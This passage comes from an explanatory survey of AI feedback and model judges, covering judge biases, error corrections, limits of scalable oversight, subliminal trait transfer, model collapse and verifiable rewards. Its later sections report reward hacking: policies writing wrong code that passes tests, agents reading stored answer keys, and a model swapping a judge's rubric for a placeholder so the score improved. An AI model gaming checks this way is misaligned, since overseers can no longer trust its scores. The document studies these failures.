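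A stronger argument for using a model judge is that it can evaluate the policy's current outputs, either by scoring them directly or by labelling fresh comparisons for a new reward model. A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues found with Pong. Lee and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why direct RLAIF beat the version with a fixed reward model. However, fresh labels correct only the errors that come from outdated data. A judge with a false preference will apply it to the new outputs too.

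Finally, judges should improve as language models do. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agreement with people on summaries rose from 62.7 percent for the smallest version of PaLM 2 to 73.8 for the middle one and 78.0 for the largest. Bai and colleagues found a similar trend on 438 test comparisons, and expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. These results are good evidence that larger models predict human judgments better, but little evidence that they can judge better than people, because the tests would mark a judge wrong for correcting a human mistake. Bai and colleagues wrote that supervising powerful AI with AI would depend on the supervisor's abilities keeping pace with those of the system it supervises, and on the supervisor staying faithful to its developers' goals.

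### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues trained on equal numbers of human and model labels, but a fixed budget buys far more model labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared the two at equal spending. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and write summaries, using either human or synthetic preference pairs. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two final answers, and a 32-billion-parameter judge voted 32 times on which answer was better. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

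The researchers estimated that a human example cost $1.30, based on an earlier project that had paid crowd workers at least $60,000. A synthetic example cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, and about 99 percent of that went to the judge's votes. For helpfulness, $400 bought about 300 human examples or 39,000 synthetic ones. The ratio depends heavily on the task, since human comparisons of short video clips cost Christiano and colleagues less than a cent each.

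The researchers measured success by win rate, or how often a judge preferred a model's answer to a reference answer. On helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, two of the models stopped improving, and the third's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when spending reached $1,000. HelpSteer3, the best human data, made little difference at up to $1,000, which bought only 769 examples. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data did not catch up with synthetic data for any of them. Llama 3.1, for example, reached 59 percent with $13,000 of human data and 72 percent with synthetic data.

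The slow start of human data fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the early ceiling of synthetic data to its quality, since all of it came from one small model and one judge. A stronger model and judge might raise the ceiling. For a company that trains large models, $13,000 is a small expense, so the ceiling matters more than the price.

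Human data was not always good either. Another dataset used votes on Reddit comments as a measure of people's preferences, and training on it eventually made all three models worse than they were before. Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better of the two.

The win rates also came from a model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. To check its verdicts, two of the paper's authors judged the same 50 comparisons for each task.

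| Who agreed | Helpful answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, but with 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points. On summaries, the two people agreed only slightly more often than chance, so their choices were a poor standard for testing the judge. The synthetic data also reflected another model judge's preferences. If the two judges share preferences that people don't have, the win rates overstate the value of synthetic data, and a check this small can't rule that out. The study is strong evidence that synthetic data costs far less for a given win rate, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the resulting models, particularly for summaries.

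### Cheap labels and missing audits

In *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, Liu (2023) worries that the savings encourage people to trust model labels without checking them. Employers of human labellers have developed safeguards over many years, including spot checks, payment schemes that reward careful work and software that looks for errors. Some employers also let workers dispute corrections. Liu wants a separate auditing process for model labels, but expects it to be difficult because models and people make different kinds of mistakes, and an auditor used to careless workers' errors may miss a model's.

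Liu cites a test in which GPT-4 classified reviews as positive or negative with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent for well-trained workers. That small gap in accuracy means GPT-4 made about 50 percent more errors. Human labels need auditing too. Liu found a harmful conversation marked as harmless in data Anthropic published for safety training.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the case for audits. GPT-3's score rose almost sixfold after it was trained on its own examples, though nearly half of them were faulty. The score did not reveal the faults, which the researchers found only because one of them had read 200 examples. Bai and colleagues raised a related concern about their own method, that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release systems that people have hardly observed. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping trained human experts as the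 standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Control through written instructions

If models write the tasks, the answers and the grades, people's main remaining influence may be the instructions they give the judge. Bai and colleagues described the idea behind Constitutional AI as human supervision that comes only from the principles and a few worked examples. They saw this as an improvement in one respect, because anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of separate labels. In their experiment, however, people also supplied all the helpfulness labels, and crowd workers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the models.

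It is less clear how much control the wording gives. Yuan and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for scoring answers on a five-point scale. The judge's ranking of pairs of answers matched people's 65.1 percent of the time with one set and only 26.6 percent with the other. The second figure is so far below 50 percent that it suggests many answers received equal scores. In Lee and colleagues' tests, replacing a one-line instruction with a detailed definition of a good summary raised agreement with people only from 76.1 to 77.4 percent. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not make the revised answers less harmful, although rewording some principles seemed to make the final model less accusatory.

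These results are compatible if the judge has already learned standards for good summaries and harmful answers from its training text and earlier fine-tuning. Whether it applies those standards can then depend on how clear its instructions are. But a principle that mentions "ethical" behaviour doesn't define the word, so much of its meaning comes from the judge's training rather than from the person who wrote the principle.

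Instructions can also have unintended effects, whether people or models follow them. Anthropic asked its workers to choose the less harmful answer and ended up with an assistant that avoided difficult subjects. The researchers discovered this by reading the assistant's answers, and then changed what they asked for. A model judge would have applied the original instruction to hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers at little cost, with the same result. Written instructions therefore give people control only if someone can read the trained model's outputs and recognise that they are not what was intended.

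## Errors of model judges, and judging a stronger model (2023–2026)

Since 2023, researchers have measured many systematic errors in model judges and developed ways to correct for them. Most of these corrections need some human labels, and they save much less human work when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which is the case scalable oversight has to address.

### Position, length and formatting

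*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's biases from its ordinary errors. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 makes an error because it misjudges the content. A judge is biased if its verdict shifts when something irrelevant changes, for example when a wrong answer gains a citation to a made-up textbook. The paper lists 12 biases, including preferences for answers that sound confident, agree with the user or are said to have majority support.

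Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of equally good answers. In some pairs, one answer had markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

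| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57 percent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Some preference for formatting might be reasonable, since it makes text easier to read. The preference for length has limits. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

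Newer and larger models seem less biased toward wordy answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, with five fully correct answers in each set, and added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to some answers. When they ranked the answers by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the top five included only 56 percent of the correct answers on average. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the top five included all the correct answers, though the team tested Opus on just one set.

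The two studies disagree about position bias. Soumik found almost no preference for the first or second answer, with scores of 0.04 or less, but the two answers in that test were identical, and a judge that detects this can declare a tie. Xu and colleagues had judges choose between different answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their estimates imply that Claude Opus 4.8 would pick the first of two equally good answers about 80 percent of the time, and that an older DeepSeek model would pick the second about 92 percent of the time. Position bias therefore still matters when answers are close in quality and the judge must choose.

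### Corrections that help and corrections that do harm

Position bias is the easiest bias to correct. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the program counts a win only if both verdicts agree. Swapping the order does not correct a preference for longer answers. Soumik combined swapping with a list of criteria and a request to reason step by step. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions by Zheng and colleagues, this raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement of all, 71 percent, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.

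Another approach is to train the judge on pairs in which the worse answer has a feature that judges tend to favor, such as extra length or a false citation. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the judges became less biased and kept most of their general ability.

A developer can also estimate how much a judge favours length and subtract that amount from the scores. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this helped on some data and hurt on others. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs that includes tricky cases, where the worse answer looks more attractive. On one tricky subset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40 percent of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13 percent. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's accuracy there from 58 to 86 percent. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries were better on average,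 and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52 to 43 percent.

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73 percent of the time, a gap of one point in the Bradley–Terry model. The long answer may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add a point for length. More comparisons would not show which, because both explanations predict the same verdicts on this pair and on any other pair in which each answer has a fixed length. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts. Even with 26 times as many comparisons, the data contained no information about how much of the gap came from quality and how much from length. Subtracting a length bonus in effect assumes that length and quality are unrelated.

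One solution is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them, so that any preference must come from the wording. Another is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it does not reduce agreement with them. With five labels, this rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. But the rule was cautious, and even with 40 labels it applied the correction in only 59 percent of the cases where length was misleading.

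### Recovering the true score

A judge's errors also distort the scores that developers report. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, the judge accepts 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so the model appears to be right 60 percent of the time. In general,

apparent accuracy = a × θ + (1 − r) × (1 − θ)

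where θ is the true accuracy, a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Solving for θ gives

θ = (apparent accuracy + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, the true value. It dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). The judge in the example overstates the accuracy of any model below 75 percent and understates it for any model above that. It would score a perfect model at 90 percent and a model that is always wrong at 30 percent, so a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as 6.

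The judge's verdicts alone do not reveal a and r. A score of 60 percent could also come from a perfect judge and a model that is right 60 percent of the time. People therefore have to label some of the answers and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers labelled, the margin of error on θ in the example is about 9 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The margin would be smaller, about 7 points, if people ignored the judge, labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and counted the right ones.

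A method called prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the people's count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = share right in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on all answers − its acceptance rate on the sample)

Suppose people find 54 percent of the sample right, and the judge accepts 63 percent of the sample but 60 percent of all answers. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of right answers than the full set, so the estimate should be lower. The best λ for this judge is 0.625, which gives 54 − 0.625 × (63 − 60) ≈ 52 percent. The margin of error falls to about 5.5 points with 200 labels. Without the judge, that margin would require 320.

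With few labels, an estimate of the judge's error rates can be far off by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates these rates together with the model's failure rate, and keeps them within a range that the labelled data makes plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30 percent.

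### Reusing a correction on a different model

The 1978 formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, people can measure them once and apply the correction to all later models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing error rates this way can go badly wrong.

Suppose model A is right 60 percent of the time and model B 50 percent, and researchers measured the judge's error rates only on A. The judge accepts 90 percent of right answers from either model. It rejects 70 percent of A's wrong answers but only 50 percent of B's, because B's mistakes are more convincing. The judge therefore accepts 66 percent of A's answers and 70 percent of B's. The correction gives A its true 60 percent but gives B 67 percent, which widens the worse model's apparent lead from 4 points to 7. The formula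 divides by a + r − 1, where a is the share of right answers the judge accepts and r is the share of wrong answers it rejects, so a weaker judge magnifies the effect of any difference in error rates between the models.

Fiedler found differences of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. With Mistral Large as the judge, a + r − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. A value of 0 would mean the verdicts carried no information. In one comparison of two models, the shared correction ranked the less accurate one first with high confidence.

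Training can produce the same problem within a single model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF than before. An estimate of the trained model's accuracy based on the evaluators' error rates before training would therefore have been too high.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels any such method could save when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. They first warned that such a judge can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, while model B gets those 80 and 10 others right. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong, so A scores 95 percent and B scores 90,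 although B is better.

Human labels can correct for a model judge's errors, but if the judge is weak, the corrected result depends mostly on the labels. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge gets 90 of its 100 verdicts right. In the best case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers and wrongly rejects ten right ones. The 80 answers it accepts are then all right, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

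The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which is p × (1 − p) for a yes-or-no quantity with probability p. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, only the rejected fifth of the answers remain uncertain, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8. If the model and the judge were both right 99 percent of the time, the factor would be 1.98.

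Dorner and colleagues prove that a model judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2 if its verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers of the model it judges. This limit holds for any number of verdicts and for any method of combining them with human labels whose estimates are correct on average. The theorem assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method has no information about which questions the judge is more likely to get wrong. When the researchers relaxed the last two assumptions by dividing questions into groups, the reduction for the strongest models still rarely exceeded a factor of 2.

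In practice the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the factor stayed below 2 for nearly every combination of judge and model, including some in which the judge was stronger. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model than its judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to 2 in some cases but never reached it.

The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at grading with the model's accuracy at answering, so it does not apply when checking is much easier than solving. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous computing power, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, it can reduce the labels needed by a factor of at most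 2/ε. For a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, that limit is 20. On multiple-choice questions, checking is usually no easier than answering, because recognising the right option takes the same knowledge as choosing it.

The result also limits only how cheaply developers can measure how good a model is. A model might still improve by training on a weaker judge's labels, as Noisy Student did with its teacher's.

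### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

How often checking an answer is easier than solving a problem depends on the task. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions with definite answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, such as how a telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, collected answers to all 200 from six language models, and had people mark the 1,200 answers as right or wrong. Five of the six models then served as judges.

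The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human graders when picking the right answer from a pair. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Reference answer shown to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

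Without a reference, GPT-4o therefore judged well only on questions it could answer itself. The questions it got wrong may have been harder for anyone to grade, but that can't be the main explanation, because a correct reference restored most of the agreement. The other four judges showed the same pattern. Without a reference, Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

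Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. GPT-4o answers that people had verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones, while references containing a deliberate error were worse than no reference at all. Unintended errors are common in practice. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

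These models are now two years old, and current ones would answer many more of the questions correctly. But stronger judges must also grade stronger models, and the finding applies to whichever questions the judge still gets wrong. A model that trains on its own verdicts, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, most needs feedback on those questions.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, a bias known as self-preference. One likely cause is that a model makes the same mistake when grading as it did when answering. Showing the judge a human-written reference answer reduced the difference.

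### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that different models often make the same mistakes. A judge may therefore repeat the policy's mistakes even when it is a different model. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce.

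For example, suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of questions with four options. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and both wrong on 4 percent. When both were wrong, they would choose the same option a third of the time, so they would agree on 65.3 percent of all questions. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42, where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical answers. The researchers' full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

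Model judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. A judge's preference for its own output is therefore the extreme case of this pattern. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. The researchers did not establish why, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text, and many are also trained on other models' output.

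Because model judges make similar mistakes, a majority vote among several of them has limited benefit, as it did with ImageNet's workers. Agreement between judges from different companies is therefore weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than it appears.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

A model trained on another model's output can pick up its preferences as well as its mistakes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They used a program to discard every output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before.

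Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly hostile after learning to write insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Its student still gave harmful replies to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not carry a hidden message that any model could learn. Changing a model's parameters to make it favor owls also slightly changes everything else it writes, including its numbers. Training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate those numbers pushes it toward the same change. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for small changes. In the simplest case, let Δ be the teacher's change in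 parameters and J a matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the outputs. The student's update is then proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this update with Δ is proportional to the squared length of JΔ, which cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

Checking training data for bad content therefore does not guarantee that a student model will be free of its teacher's faults. This matters for methods such as Constitutional AI, in which models from the same family write the answers, judge them and learn from them. But the student models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments learned to imitate text the teacher had written. A student that learns only from a judge's choices between answers receives much less information about the judge, and the experiments do not show how much of a trait would pass that way.

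Copying can also lose information. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. In what they called model collapse, the text got worse with each generation and eventually turned into nonsense.

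Rare cases disappear first. A sample of 100 examples has a 90 percent chance of missing something that occurs once in 1,000, and a model trained without it will not produce it for the next generation. Variety also shrinks. If a program starts with 100 random numbers, then repeatedly fits a normal distribution to them and replaces them with 100 draws from the fit, the variance falls by an average of 1 percent per round, leaving 37 percent after 100 rounds.

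Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away their old data. When the researchers added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. They also analysed linear regression, which fits straight lines to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model, or 10 times after ten generations. If the data accumulates, the error grows only as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, because each new dataset is a smaller share of the total. It reaches 1.55 times the first model's error after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times.

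Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly slowed the decline. Model collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who discard human data or can't tell it apart from model output. Keeping human data protects against random errors that build up over generations, but it protects less against a judge's systematic preferences, which push every new dataset in the same direction.

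### When the experts' answers are wrong

All the corrections for a judge's errors depend on trusted labels, but for the hardest problems even experts' labels contain mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. They first concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the solutions, most of these mistakes turned out to be the experts' own. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra had failed on only one problem.

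Mistakes also became harder to notice as the models got better. Chandra and colleagues describe the errors of Claude Opus, the next most accurate model, as subtle, whereas some errors by the weaker models would have been obvious to an expert.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, and it misses any mistake that the expert and the model both made. Before the corrections, the experts' solutions contained more errors than Astra's answers, so in the terms of Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which applies to human graders as well as models, the answer key was the less accurate judge. Yet the experts could recognise their mistakes once a different answer gave them a reason to look, so even here they found checking easier than solving.

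## Rewards computed by answer checks, tests and proof checkers (2024–2026)

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution, run software tests or check a proof. Training a language model on the results of such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The same method had worked for AlphaZero, where the rules of the game determined who had won. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason at length, but published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in full. Developers have since tried to extend the approach to tasks without an exact check, where many of the errors of model judges recur.

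### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. The model they produced, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by repeating four steps:

1. Take a question that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests. Have the model write 16 answers, each preceded by its reasoning.
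2. Check each answer. For mathematics, a program compares the final result with the known one, and for code it runs the tests. A second reward encourages the model to mark where its reasoning ends and its answer begins.
3. Compare each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
4. Make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The last two steps use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer a number called its advantage:

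advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers that receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of everything in the first and fourth answers, including any faulty steps that didn't make the final answer wrong, and lowers the probability of the other two.

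If only one answer in 16 is right, it gets an advantage of +3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance of at least one success in 16 tries, but at 1 percent the chance is only 15 percent. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve sometimes.

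PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. It also limits the size of each update and includes a drift penalty like the one in RLHF.

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 updates, each on 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's reasoning also became much longer. It learned to recheck its steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often.

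### Where the ability came from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added readable examples, further fine-tuning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
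| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate in general chat) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Answer checks alone were enough for mathematics and science, but not for following instructions or writing answers that people like. Guo and colleagues used the reward models in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking.

The original model already had much of the ability that training brought out. Its training text included much mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how much such preparation matters, using versions of OLMo 2, an open model, saved at different points in its earlier training. Each version received 500 reinforcement learning updates on simple arithmetic word problems. The earliest versions improved little with any reward. Later ones improved when the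 rewards were correct, and the latest improved greatly even when the rewards were random.

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so those gains must have come from abilities the model already had. So a higher score after training on verifiable rewards is weak evidence that the model learned something new from the checks, unless a comparison with random rewards rules out this explanation.

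Developers have nevertheless come to depend on the method. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining, and that it runs across about a million environments, which are tasks with their own tools and scoring. The model Beam, for example, trained on text for just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then did four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, producing more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

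### How a policy can cheat a check

An answer check evaluates only the final answer, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number earns full reward, and a guess on a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Wen and colleagues' policy learned to write incorrect programs that passed the tests.

The program that runs the check can also have faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise a score. No model's parameters changed, but the search for higher scores found such faults much as reinforcement learning does. Some agents found stored answer keys and scored 100 percent on tasks where their true success rate was 68 percent.

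In another case, a model was optimizing a judge's scoring guide so that the judge's ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5, would match human ratings. The model replaced the guide with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's many 4s and 5s. The system therefore adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

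Wahi still trusts fixed checks more than model judges and lets a failed check overrule a judge's approval. Wahi also adds test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and previously accepted results.

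A number is even if it equals n + n for some whole number n. To show that the sum of two even numbers, a = m + m and b = k + k, is also even, a proof must supply a number that, added to itself, gives a + b. If it supplies m + k, the proof checker Lean confirms that (m + m) + (k + k) = (m + k) + (m + k) and accepts the proof. If it supplies m × k, Lean rejects it. The same procedure works for a proof with millions of steps, where a human grader might miss a gap. Lean would not accept such a proof until somebody had filled the gap.

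People can therefore confirm a result that they could not have found and may not be able to follow. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in topology. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the conjecture concerns the four-dimensional sphere, which is the counterpart in five-dimensional space of a ball's two-dimensional surface. According to the conjecture, if a smooth space can be matched with this sphere point by point by a map that is continuous in both directions, it can also be matched by a map that is smooth in both directions, meaning roughly that the map has no sharp corners or infinitely steep places.

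The function y = x³ shows the difference. It matches the number line with itself, and both it and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous. But the cube root is infinitely steep at zero, so this matching is not smooth in both directions. The two lines still count as the same, because y = x is a smooth matching. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which every possible matching fails. The usual way to prove this is to compute an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces with a smooth matching, and show that it differs between the two spaces.

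Lean accepted a proof that such a space exists. The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. OpenAI's six accompanying papers argue for further results, including that there are infinitely many of these spaces, but the Lean theorem does not cover those results.

One of the papers also reaches the main result by a second route, using tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but noted that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison was partly joking, and was unusually well placed to judge the argument by reading it, but still began work on a Lean version and invited others to help with their own AI systems.

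People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose the definition of "smoothly equivalent" tested one particular matching, rather than whether any smooth matching exists. Testing y = x³ would then make the number line count as different from itself, and Lean would accept an easy but worthless disproof of the conjecture. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore first asks whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions. Checking the statement is much easier than checking the proof, because the statement is short and relies on definitions that topologists know well. But formal checking is possible only where people can write down exactly what they want, and nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice, for example.

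### Rubrics scored by a model judge

For such tasks, developers can divide the judgment into smaller ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each training question its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether to wait until morning. The rubric might give a weight of 5 to advising emergency care, 2 to naming other warning signs and 1 to using plain language. An answer that recommends emergency care in plain language gets 6/8 = 0.75. An answer that lists the warning signs in plain language but advises waiting gets 3/8 = 0.375. GRPO uses these rewards in the same way as the results of an answer check. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments on medical questions, rubric rewards worked better than asking the judge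 for a single overall rating.

A rubric can also supply knowledge that the judge lacks, much as correct reference answers did in Krumdick and colleagues' tests. But the judge must still be able to tell whether each criterion is met, and it ignores any fault the rubric does not mention.

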